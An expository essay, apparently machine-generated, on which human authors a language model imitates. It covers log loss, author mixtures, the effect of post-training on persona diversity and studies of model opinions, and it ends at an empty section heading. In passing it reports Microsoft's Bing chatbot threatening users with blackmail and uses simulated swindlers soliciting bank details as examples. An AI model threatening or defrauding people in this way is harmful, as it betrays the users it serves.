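# Which humans a language model imitates

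## How predicting text becomes imitating people

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly written by people, by adjusting the network's internal numbers until it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. The chat assistants in common use are first trained this way.

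That recipe involves only statistics over strings of text, not people. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) traces the idea to Claude Shannon, who in 1951 described how to estimate next-letter probabilities from a body of text and then use them to generate more. Yet a modern model can produce a eulogy, a forum quarrel or a begging letter that reads as if a particular sort of person had written it. Explaining how takes one line of mathematics and one fact about where text comes from.

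### What the training minimises

Given any context, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a document, given the tokens before it, gives the probability of the whole document, so a model that predicts next tokens also models whole speeches, letters and novels.

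Training needs a score, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, or log loss. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over the corpus. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token at a probability of one half costs one bit, a token at one in a thousand costs about ten. Write p for the distribution of the training text and q for the model's. The loss H(p, q) then splits in two:

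H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. Changing the model does not affect it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, which is the average number of extra bits needed when q is used to predict text that comes from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. So the only way to lower the loss is to bring q closer to p. With enough representative text and enough training, as Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, the model's distribution approaches the distribution of what humans write in the same context.

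Because the loss is averaged over the training text, leaving out something that occurs there raises it sharply. Suppose that a quarter of the people who answer a certain question in the corpus lie. A model that gives the lie a probability of 25% has an average loss of about 0.81 bits per answer, which is the minimum. A model that gives it 50% averages 1 bit. A model that gives it only 1%, as a designer might prefer, averages about 1.67 bits, because it gives almost no probability to a quarter of the answers. If the model gives the lie zero probability, the loss is infinite. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) call log loss a coverage metric for this reason in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*.

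As janus points out, training a model to predict text favours realism over correctness. When a person is wrong, a realistic prediction of what they would write is wrong too.

Researchers call a model that has had only this predictive training a base model. Real base models fall short of the ideal, sometimes by making errors that no human author made. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) likewise says that one cannot expect a model's divergence from that distribution to come close to zero. The 2025 paper also proves that a well-fitted base model will make certain errors even if every sentence in its corpus is true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, one should expect the model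 to invent dates for at least a fifth of birthdays.

Imitation gets worse as the text gets longer, because the network trains on genuine text but in use continues its own output, so small errors compound. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a worst-case bound under which even a small cross-entropy gives little control over what a model generates. The measured effect is milder than the worst case. Cao and colleagues sampled continuations of up to 1,024 tokens from base models in four families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. The models' uncertainty per token rose as the text went on, while their loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. For encyclopedia articles and stories, larger models did hardly better than small ones. At a typical rate from their fits, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

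Language models imitate people much more closely over a single turn of conversation than over pages of text. Kang and colleagues used five collections of dialogue, from Reddit threads to people talking with chatbots, and compared the probability a model gives to the human's next remark with the probability it gives to remarks it generates itself. For base models the two were nearly equal, as we would expect if both kinds of remark came from about the same distribution.

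### Why the next word depends on the writer

The people who wrote the text chose their words based on what they knew and wanted. They left most of this unstated, but it affects what comes next, so a predictor that can estimate it will have a lower loss than one that cannot.

Continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of him. The next reply in a forum argument depends on whether the person posting it is a pedant, a peacemaker or someone eager to take offence. Deception is harder to predict. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a dishonest car dealer with two customers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and one who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer should lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so predicting his next message requires knowing his aim and what he thinks each customer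 already knows.

Continuing a story also requires a model to track what several people want and know. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story about Linda, who wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. In the model's continuation, David has been after the same job for months without telling her, and he writes her a lukewarm reference, which makes sense for someone who wants to get the job and keep the friendship. To write that continuation, the model had to distinguish Linda's wishes from David's, and what Linda knows from what is true.

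A language model has to generalise because, as janus observes, the great majority of prompts that yield coherent text never occur in the training data. The writer's traits are an efficient thing to generalise from, since one guess about who is speaking improves the predictions of many words. In principle, a vast table of contexts and their continuations could achieve a low loss without inferring these traits, but no corpus is big enough to fill it.

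That argument is about incentives, and training might still have produced a different solution. Andreas (2022) tested it in *Language Models as Agent Models* with an invented encyclopedia that had three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of 10,000 articles listed ten propositions from a single author, with no label showing the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict this text. By the fifth token of an article, a simple linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. The state also affected what the network wrote. When he set it at the start to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

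Andreas reports that a 2017 experiment had already found something similar with real text. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One neuron came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value predicted whether the rating was favourable or unfavourable with 92% accuracy. By setting that value high or low, the experimenters could make the generated reviews positive or negative.

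Both are easy cases, since one involves only three types of author and the other a single attitude. Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions. He opens with a passage from a GPT-3 model whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also says she always made it for them in childhood. An author with coherent beliefs would not write both. Models have improved a great deal since, but the defensible claim is still that they represent authors to some degree.

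### The model and the character it voices

A persona is a consistent set of traits, beliefs and aims that the model can imitate. It may be based on a real person, a fictional character or an AI. David and the car dealer are both personas.

The helpful assistant is also a character the model can imitate, but someone has to elicit it. Given only a question, a base model may answer it, elaborate on it, or continue whatever story the question seems to belong to. Developers first addressed this by writing the start of a transcript, with a few exchanges between a user and a helpful assistant, and putting the real question at the end. A helpful reply is then the most likely continuation. Marks and colleagues mention one such prompt with fourteen sample conversations. Developers now also use post-training, which adjusts the network itself through examples or rewards so that the assistant's replies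 are more helpful and accurate and less harmful. The resulting character, whose replies the user reads, is the assistant persona.

Post-training makes a language model more consistent but less like people in general. When Kang and colleagues ran their comparison on the post-trained versions of the same models, those versions gave very high probability to their own remarks and much lower probability to what people had actually said.

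It is easy to confuse the assistant with the model, since the user only ever meets the assistant. But David's selfishness is not a property of the network that wrote him, any more than it would be of a novelist. The two can also come apart in practice. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. No poem came. The model continued the text as though the request were a fragment of a programmer's notebook file, and filled in the file's technical settings. With no conversation in the context there was no assistant to write the poem. (They also found exceptions, in which the assistant's preferences leaked into text outside its own turns.)

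### Early history of the idea

janus published *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Theorists of AI safety had spent the previous decade, as the blog Astral Codex Ten recalls, arguing over three designs: agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT was none of them. It was a simulator, a general rule for how text unfolds, and the characters in the text were its simulacra. The comparison was with physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course material, although those laws moved the pen. In the same way a predictor can voice characters with any aims at all, including opposed ones in the same scene, without sharing them.

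janus gave a good argument against the view, held by some readers, that GPT is an agent whose only goal is to play roles. Such an agent should steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, but next-token training gives no incentive to do so, because the model never acts on its own output during training. The argument doesn't automatically extend to training by reward, where developers sample the model's output and score it.

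Andreas reached a compatible picture in the same year from computational linguistics, and supported it with experiments. In May 2023 Shanahan and colleagues described it as role play, but with a dialogue system closer to an improviser who has not settled on a part than to an actor who has studied one in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up and asks for the answer. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with everything it said before. The chatbot had never settled on one object, and in their view it likewise maintains a range of characters that the conversation so far has not ruled out, rather than a single character.

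They wrote after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. They interpreted these episodes as the model playing a character rather than revealing a hidden self. The training text contains many jilted lovers and vengeful machines, and the conversations had made such a character likely to come next. This gave them little comfort, because a system with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a part. They also limited the argument to base models and warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacrum might begin to break down under reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues, who credit all three works, extend the account to post-trained assistants and call it the persona selection model. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

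Some people hope that a good enough imitator of humans would be about as safe as a human. But the same network can continue a text as Linda, David, the car dealer, or the machine that kills its crew in a film. These characters aren't equally trustworthy, so how far we can trust the imitator depends on whom it is imitating at the time.

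## One model as a mixture of many authors

Training text seldom states everything about who is speaking, so a base model has to allow for everyone who might be. Kang and colleagues write the ideal prediction as a weighted sum over those speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the context (all the text so far), and u is a continuation, such as the next remark in a conversation. The variable z is everything about the speaker that affects the remark but that the context leaves open, such as who they are, what they believe, what mood they are in and what they want. The term p(u | c, z) is the probability that a speaker in state z would continue with u. The term p(z | c) is the weight on that state, which is the probability, given the text so far, that the speaker is in state z. The integral, called the author mixture, multiplies the two terms for every possible state and adds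 up the results. With only a few kinds of speaker, it is an ordinary sum.

The weights follow from Bayes' rule:

p(z | c) ∝ p(c | z) p(z)

The prior weight p(z) is the probability of that kind of speaker before there is any context. It is based on the amount of text rather than the number of people, so people who write more get more weight. The factor p(c | z) is the probability that such a speaker would have written the context. Conditioning multiplies the two for each z and rescales the results so that the weights sum to 1. This changes the model's predictions without changing the network.

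### Two sentences from a swindler

Suppose only two kinds of people write emails about investments. Honest writers have a prior weight of 0.99 and swindlers 0.01. The email so far contains a sentence that swindlers write 100 times as often as honest writers do, perhaps a promise of guaranteed returns for anyone who pays today.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a swindler start at 1 to 99. The sentence multiplies them by 100, which makes them 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. A second sentence of the same strength makes them 10,000 to 99, or about 99%. (The second sentence has to be new evidence. If everyone who writes the first goes on to write the second, it adds nothing.)

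Suppose a swindler's next sentence asks for the reader's bank details half the time, and an honest writer's does so one time in a thousand. The model gives that request a probability of about 0.6% when the context contains no incriminating sentence, 25% after one such sentence, and just under 50% after two. A persona with a prior weight of one in a million would reach a weight of 50% after only three sentences of this strength. A sentence that honest people write 100 times as often as swindlers do would lower the swindler's weight from 50% back to 1%.

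### The average person, the most probable person and a person drawn at random

"The model imitates humans" could mean several things, and they differ in what they imply about the swindler.

Calling a model a mixture of many authors could mean three things. Suppose the mixture contains ninety-nine honest writers and one swindler, all weighted equally. The model could write like the average of them, which would make every email slightly dishonest. It could write like the most probable kind of author, in which case every email is honest until the context raises the swindler's weight above one half. Or it could write like one author drawn at random according to the weights, so that about one email in a hundred is written as the swindler would write it. Over a million emails with no context that points to the swindler, that makes about ten thousand swindles.

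Exact sampling from an author mixture gives the person drawn at random. That isn't obvious, because the software draws one token at a time and at no point chooses a speaker. But it follows from the formula. Write the continuation as tokens x₁ to xₙ, and x₍<t₎ for the tokens before the t-th. At each step the model's prediction is

p(xₜ | c, x₍<t₎) = ∫ p(xₜ | c, x₍<t₎, z) p(z | c, x₍<t₎) dz

The weights here already take account of the tokens generated so far. By Bayes' rule, each of these predictions equals the probability of the first t tokens divided by the probability of the first t − 1. When we multiply all the steps together, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, and what remains is

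p(x₁ … xₙ | c) = ∫ p(z | c) p(x₁ | c, z) p(x₂ | c, x₁, z) … p(xₙ | c, x₍<n₎, z) dz

The right-hand side describes a different procedure, which draws one speaker with probability p(z | c) and then writes every token as that speaker would. Any given text has the same probability under both procedures, so nobody could tell from the output which one produced it.

Suppose half the writers on a forum always use British spelling and half always use American, and the next post contains the words for colour and favourite, in that order. The model is equally likely to write "colour" or "color". Once "colour" is in the text, the American writers have a weight of zero, so the model is certain to spell the second word "favourite". Half the posts are therefore entirely in British spelling and half entirely in American. If the weights stayed at one half for every word, as they would for an average writer,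 half the posts would mix the two. The formula averages probabilities over speakers, but it doesn't merge the speakers into one.

Only the text so far defines the speaker a model has sampled, so running the model again from the same point can produce a different speaker, as in the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe. Kang and colleagues note that when researchers simulate a person by giving a model a few demographic traits, two runs will probably invent different further traits. They don't count this as an error, since the description fits many people and each run has simulated a different one. They conclude that a researcher who wants to keep talking to the same person has to keep the invented details in the context, or start from a life story long enough to single out one person.

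Developers often change the sampling, usually by setting a temperature, T. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so that a temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one favours the likelier tokens, and one near zero always picks the likeliest. If the honest writer and the swindler would start with different words, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the swindler's share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, which is close to imitating only the most probable person. Lowering the temperature offers no protection once the context makes the swindler the most probable person. After the two incriminating sentences, a temperature of 0.5 raises his share from 99% to 99.99%.

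Temperature acts on tokens rather than speakers, so lowering it can shrink the share of the largest group of speakers. Suppose that 40% of speakers would open with "No", and two other groups of 30% each would both open with "Well". "Well" then has a probability of 60%. At a temperature of 0.5, the largest group's share falls from 40% to 31%, and at a temperature near zero it vanishes.

### What post-training does to the spread of speakers

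Kang and colleagues tested whether real models behave like such a mixture. They used seven pairs of models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, each a base model and its post-trained version, and they give full results for six pairs. They took 1,024 contexts from each of Reddit, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat (the last two are archives of people talking to chatbots), 807 from MultiWOZ, in which people ask for help with things like restaurant bookings, and 306 from DialOp, in which one person helps another plan a trip. For each context, every model wrote the human's next turn eight times.

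They compare the perplexity of human and generated replies, which should be about equal if the model is an exact mixture. Perplexity is a rescaling of the log loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. A second measure, MAUVE, compares whole collections of replies. It groups human and generated replies into clusters of similar text and scores how similarly the two sets are spread across the clusters, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. A model loses points both for missing things that people say and for adding things that they don't. A third measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct meanings there are among the eight replies to one context.

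Here are three of the pairs on Reddit:

| Model | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on its own replies | MAUVE | Distinct replies out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
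| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

When the post-trained Qwen3 model generates its own replies, it effectively chooses among about three tokens at each step. Replies by actual Reddit users are more than six times as hard for it to predict as they are for its base model. Post-training changed Mistral far less, so the size of the effect depends on the post-training recipe.

Kang and colleagues interpret this as a change in p(z | c). In a base model, the context determines which personality is speaking. After post-training, the personality is nearly the same whatever the context, and the weights mostly vary in other respects, such as what the speaker is trying to achieve. In one of their examples, from DialOp, a simulated traveller with a private list of preferences is asked how they are. The human and the base model both replied that they were alright. The post-trained model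 said that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per turn on average, compared with about 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

The figures for base models are good, but not as good as Kang and colleagues' phrase "near-parity" suggests. In 26 of the 30 combinations of base model and corpus, the model's own replies had a higher perplexity than the human ones, and on the two chatbot archives it was typically about twice as high. Sampling seems to lead these models into odder text than people write, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that a model's uncertainty grows as it continues its own output. MAUVE is also much lower in conversations with a fixed task. Base models score 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and the chatbot archives (except Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 0.86 and 0.82 on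 the archives), but only 0.62 to 0.71 on MultiWOZ and 0.46 to 0.64 on DialOp. On MultiWOZ, the two post-trained Qwen2.5 models score slightly higher than their base versions.

These measures also don't count speakers directly, since one person could give eight different replies and eight people could give the same one. The prompts differed too. The post-trained models were instructed to act as the user, while the base models received only the transcript. The experiment does show that base models cover most of the range of remarks people make in open conversation, and that post-training usually narrows that range.

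### Evidence that networks infer a hidden author

A model could match the range of human remarks without inferring anything about who is making them. Andreas's invented encyclopedia, with its three types of author, is one piece of evidence that networks do make such inferences. Another line of evidence began with research on in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. If a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody had trained it to learn this way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this ability with the same formula as the author mixture, except that z is the concept behind a document rather than its author. One such concept is the way short biographies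 go from a name to a nationality to an occupation.

They proved a theorem about a predictor that has fitted its training text perfectly. Each training document comes from a concept, which governs how one word leads to the next. As a prompt gains examples, the odds of every wrong concept against the right one shrink exponentially, just as the odds of the honest writer shrank with each of the swindler's sentences. This holds if the right concept is among those that generated the training text, and if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which would not appear in a real biography.

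To see whether trained networks behave this way, the researchers generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, became more accurate as the prompt contained more and longer examples. Extra examples did not help when all the training text came from a single concept, and in-context learning also failed when the prompt was based on a concept missing from the training text. In this experiment, in-context learning amounted to selecting among concepts the network had already learned.

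Some of their results fit the simple arithmetic less well. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40%, whereas the order of the swindler's sentences makes no difference in the arithmetic. A 16-layer transformer also beat a 12-layer one, 85% to 81%, even though both had the same loss on held-out text, so loss alone doesn't determine how well a network infers what lies behind a prompt.

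Later tests of the Bayesian account have produced conflicting results. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes work in which transformers mimicked an ideal Bayesian predictor, even for classes of function absent from their training data. But *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert judgement, cites evidence from 2024 that language models violate the martingale property. A quantity has this property if its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. The swindler's weight has this property in an exact author mixture, so a sentence the model itself writes may raise or lower the weight, but the average change is zero. A network that violates the property is not doing exact Bayesian inference, and its own output could push the weights steadily in one direction.

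In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how a network trained on unlabeled true and false claims learns to tell them apart. They proposed that truthful sources resemble one another, for instance in their formal style, and that a network learns to represent them as a group. This adds a layer to z, because each text has an author and each author belongs to a type.

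One experiment used Alpaca, an early post-trained model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear classifier could use Alpaca's internal state, before it began to answer, to predict whether the answer would be true. The classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. That is better than chance but weak, and the classifier may have relied on the wording of the question, such as a false premise, rather than anything about an author.

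Their fine-tuning experiment had larger effects. Training Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions raised its rate of truthful answers on the rest from 39% to 74%, although the two sets were factually unrelated. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia brought no improvement, so practice in answering questions cannot explain the gain. Part of the gain might come from learning to answer "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while false training still lowered it to 31%.

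Joshi and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment with invented agents who write equations. Every operator has a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 to an agent who reads it as addition and 1 to an agent who reads it as subtraction. In one corpus, some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other, the agents who had used every operator were each truthful about a different set of them. The experimenters then tested small transformers on an operator that certain agents had never used in training. When the corpus included a truthful group, the network gave true answers for truthful agents on the new operator. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the most truthful of these agents, because the agent whose record most resembled his happened to be wrong about that operator.

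When the network answers for an untruthful agent, it seems to compute both the true and the false answer, then output the one that fits the agent. Whichever agent was speaking, Joshi and colleagues could read both answers from the network's internal state with accuracies between 79% and 100%, against less than 50% for the answer to an unrelated operation. Each equation began with a label for its agent, so the experiment tests how networks group authors, not whether they can recognise one from unlabelled text. For current systems, Marks and colleagues cite work on a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base model, where it appears to represent assistant-like humans.

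### Whether the network contains separate persons

The formula fits any predictor, so it cannot by itself show that a network contains persons. If z were the continuation itself, with an imaginary speaker for every possible text, the equation would hold trivially. The author mixture tells us something about the network only if a manageable number of stable speaker states explains much of what the model writes, so that what a speaker writes on one subject helps predict what that speaker writes on another. A network might instead achieve a low loss with separate habits for different topics and no consistent speaker across them.

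An answer that contradicts itself looks like a patchwork of different authors. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning, but its answer first called the sum incorrect, then called it correct and apologised for the confusion. This should hardly ever happen in an exact mixture of authors. Once the answer has called the sum wrong, most of the weight should be on authors who believe that or are joking, and they would not reverse themselves in the next line. Marks and colleagues concede that people on the internet seldom flip-flop like this over simple facts. Their best guess is that the model fails to combine two incompatible expectations of the assistant: that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and that it knows arithmetic.

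That may well be right, but the patchwork view also predicts a tendency to say no to a certain type of question. If we explain every inconsistency as a character played badly, no inconsistency can be evidence against the claim that the language model plays characters. We need to test a prediction that follows from the language model having a stable model of a person and that could turn out to be false.

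In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a situation, a choice between two answers and a one-line description of a person. They then changed one attribute of the person, such as tolerance for risk from high to low, and measured how much the odds of the two answers changed. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of base and post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attribute and type of task, they fitted a multiplier that converts the effect in the base model into the effect after post-training.

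In six of the seven pairs, these multipliers predicted the answers to new questions better than one common multiplier did, although the advantage held up in every check for only one pair, OLMo-3. They carried over poorly between models. Zhou and colleagues tried 42 transfers from one pair of models to another, adjusting only the overall strength, and in 40 of them the borrowed multipliers did worse than a common one. When the prompt was reworded, new multipliers beat the old ones in all six pairs tested. Other changes to the prompt did less harm. When only the worked examples changed, the old multipliers still beat a common one in four of six pairs, and for a smaller set of 16 attributes they stayed useful across five country settings in five models.

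The objection gains less from this than it might seem to. Different models have different training, and nothing in the author mixture says that post-training must change them in the same way. A change of wording can be evidence about who is speaking. Zhou and colleagues also inserted single traits into full personal profiles, and found that in base models a trait kept only 2 to 10% of the effect it had in isolation. A mixture would lead us to expect some shrinkage, because a detailed profile has already narrowed down the speaker and one more fact has less left to settle. (The remaining effects are so small that numerical precision can alter them.)

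The comparison with real people is more damaging. On questions from American opinion surveys, the models got the direction of the difference between two human groups right only 57 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Base models alone did no better, at 54 to 70%. Two halves of the human respondents agreed with each other 95% of the time. If these networks faithfully modeled older and younger Americans, naming the group should have moved the answers the right way far more often.

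These are small models, and Zhou and colleagues' prompts contain a label, while Kang and colleagues' contain a conversation. As Kang and colleagues argue, a few demographic traits leave nearly everything about an individual unspecified. The two studies are therefore compatible. Base models reproduce the range of what people say next in an open conversation fairly well, but they are poor at inferring what follows from a description of a person. The speaker they sample is more like a loose set of traits held together by the context than a stored individual.

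An imitated author also tends to know more than the real person would. Kang and colleagues report that base models reproduce many typical human mistakes but usually make them less often than people do. They also report that it is hard to make a model "unknow" something that the person it is imitating wouldn't know. A swindler drawn from the mixture would have a swindler's aims, but he could also use much of what the network has learned from everyone else.

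## Whose conduct the training text records

The investment swindler's prior weight of 1% was an assumption. In a real base model, his weight depends on how much of the training text reads as if a swindler wrote it, which may have little to do with how many swindlers there are. "The humans in the data" could mean any of several groups that behave very differently: everyone in a society, the people who write, the characters they invent, or the people whose actions somebody wrote about.

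### People, writers and characters

Imagine a town of 1,000 people. Nine hundred publish nothing, 90 publish 1,000 words each, and ten publish 100,000 words each. Those ten account for 92% of the town's text. Suppose also that ten of the townspeople are vicious in arguments. Five of them are among the prolific ten, and the other five never publish. Vicious people are then 1% of the town but write 46% of its words. About the silent 900, a base model trained on this text could learn only what others wrote. (Developers change the proportions again when they discard some documents and repeat others.)

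Fiction complicates this, because a kind novelist may spend 300 pages writing as a murderer. The author mixture can allow for that if we split the speaker in two:

p(u | c) = Σₐ Σₖ p(a | c) p(k | a, c) p(u | a, k, c)

Here a is the writer and k is the voice the writer is using at that point. In most emails the two are the same person. In the novel, the murderer's next line depends mostly on k, which includes his temper and what he wants the detective to believe. Whether he confesses in the last chapter depends on a. A model that takes over mid-speech will continue as the murderer, however kind the novelist is. The novelist's character still has some influence. She may leave out the details that would make the poison work, and a continuation in her manner would leave them out too.

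Murderers in novels are the novelists' inventions, and they probably explain themselves better than real murderers do. Murderers are also far more common in the training text than in the population, partly because plots need antagonists.

### What people do and what gets written down

A fraudster's letter is a harder case. Suppose that 1,000 letters in the corpus ask strangers for help with a hospital bill, and that 50 of them are frauds copied word for word from honest letters. Every sentence is equally likely from either kind of writer, so conditioning on it leaves the probabilities at 95% honest and 5% fraudulent. If nothing else in the corpus exposes the frauds, the difference between the two kinds of writer doesn't affect any token, and training doesn't push the network to represent it. The network can learn about the fraudster only from text that reveals his deceit, such as a court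 record or a warning page that reprints his letter. A base model's honest personas are therefore partly modelled on dishonest people who sounded honest.

The words of a joke mislead, but the writer is harmless. Someone on a forum might ask how to stop a cat scratching the sofa, and the most popular reply might be to give the cat the sofa. A model predicting replies on that forum should give this one a fair probability. Without the forum's name or tone, it has to divide the probability between the replies of jokers and those of people giving advice.

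In a news report of a robbery, the speaker is a journalist, so the network learns what robbers do from someone else's description. Such descriptions can affect how a model speaks as the person described, as well as how it writes about that person. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of anyone doing so.

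Most conduct is never written down, and what is written down is a biased selection. Suppose 100,000 clerks each come across an unlocked safe, and 100 of them steal from it. Each theft leads to ten articles, while one honest clerk in a thousand mentions the safe in a post. The result is 1,000 texts in which the clerk steals and about 100 in which he walks past. About 91% of the texts therefore describe a theft, although only 0.1% of the clerks stole.

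Kang and colleagues identify another gap, between what people say they will do and what they do. The training text contains many statements of intention, and people often don't carry them out. To simulate a person's choices, they therefore recommend setting the scene just after the choice and asking what the person did, since people usually report that straightforwardly.

Chatbots now write some of the training text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, observe that the default assistant persona increasingly reflects pretraining text, as users write about their conversations with chatbots. Marks and colleagues expect that if developers left emotional language alone in post-training, a new assistant would probably copy the emotional expressions common in its training text, especially those of earlier assistants. A popular chatbot can produce far more text than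 even the most prolific person, and post-training has usually narrowed the range of what it says. The more chatbot text a developer includes in the training data, the less accurate it is to call the next base model an imitator of humans.

### Whose opinions and mistakes models reproduce

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research's surveys of Americans. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers with the answers of the American public and of 60 demographic groups.

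The score depends on how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale of answers to match the human ones. For a question with N possible answers, it is 1 − distance/(N − 1), and the results are averaged over questions. Suppose everyone surveyed answers "a great deal", at the top of a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next answer down scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all", at the bottom, scores 0.

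On most topics the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Training on human feedback moved the models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. Telling a model which group to speak for usually made it represent that group better, but only modestly.

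The feedback-trained text-davinci-003 leaned towards liberals, but it matched every ideological group less closely than OpenAI's base model davinci did. Davinci scored between 0.77 and 0.79 for similarity to all five groups, from very conservative to very liberal, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 with the very conservative and 0.72 with liberals. One reason is that text-davinci-003 tended to give a group's dominant answer nearly all the time. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate no large group of Americans would match. Its liberal lean was also not uniform, since it expressed conservative views on religion.

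The base models' scores call for some caution, because a model can score well without using any information about the people it is compared with. If people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four ordered answers, a model that gives each answer 25% scores 0.83. OpenAI's small base model ada also scored higher than the larger davinci for all five ideological groups, and it is unlikely that ada had learned more about Americans.

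These models are now historical, but the question is still open. In the 2026 tests by Zhou and colleagues, models often failed to predict even which way two groups of Americans differed. Kang and colleagues leave for future work which populations are over- or under-represented in a base model's training mixture. They also report that simulated people give plausible answers to personality questionnaires, but with traits that correlate more strongly with one another than real people's do. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a network needs examples of many combinations of traits to estimate such correlations, and each combination is rare in text.

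The base models' scores on Reddit conversations suggested that style is easier to reproduce than opinion. Kang and colleagues also labelled each turn in the MultiWOZ conversations by its function, such as giving information, and compared the order of these functions over three turns. On a scale from 0 (identical to humans) to 1 (completely different), Qwen3 14B scored 0.33 as a base model and 0.39 after post-training. Mistral 24B also got slightly worse, and Qwen2.5 14B hardly changed.

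Sounding human to a judge is different from replying as a real population would. Kang and colleagues discuss a test in which judges compared a GPT model with a real person and took the model for the human 70% of the time. If the two were indistinguishable, the figure should have been 50%, so the judges could tell them apart but usually picked the wrong one as the human. A model can do well in such a test by always giving the most typically human reply, which no actual population does.

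Mistakes are part of what people write, too. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, the set of questions about popular misconceptions that Joshi and colleagues later used. The best model they tested gave truthful answers to 58% of its 817 questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This makes sense for a predictor, since a larger model fits its text more closely and plenty of people have written that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. (Some of them believed it, and others were joking or writing fiction.)

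Those scores come from models much weaker than today's. Further training can also change the answers a lot, as it did with Alpaca. But the misconceptions persist in base models, which Kang and colleagues found still make many typical human mistakes.

### Fictional AIs and the assistant

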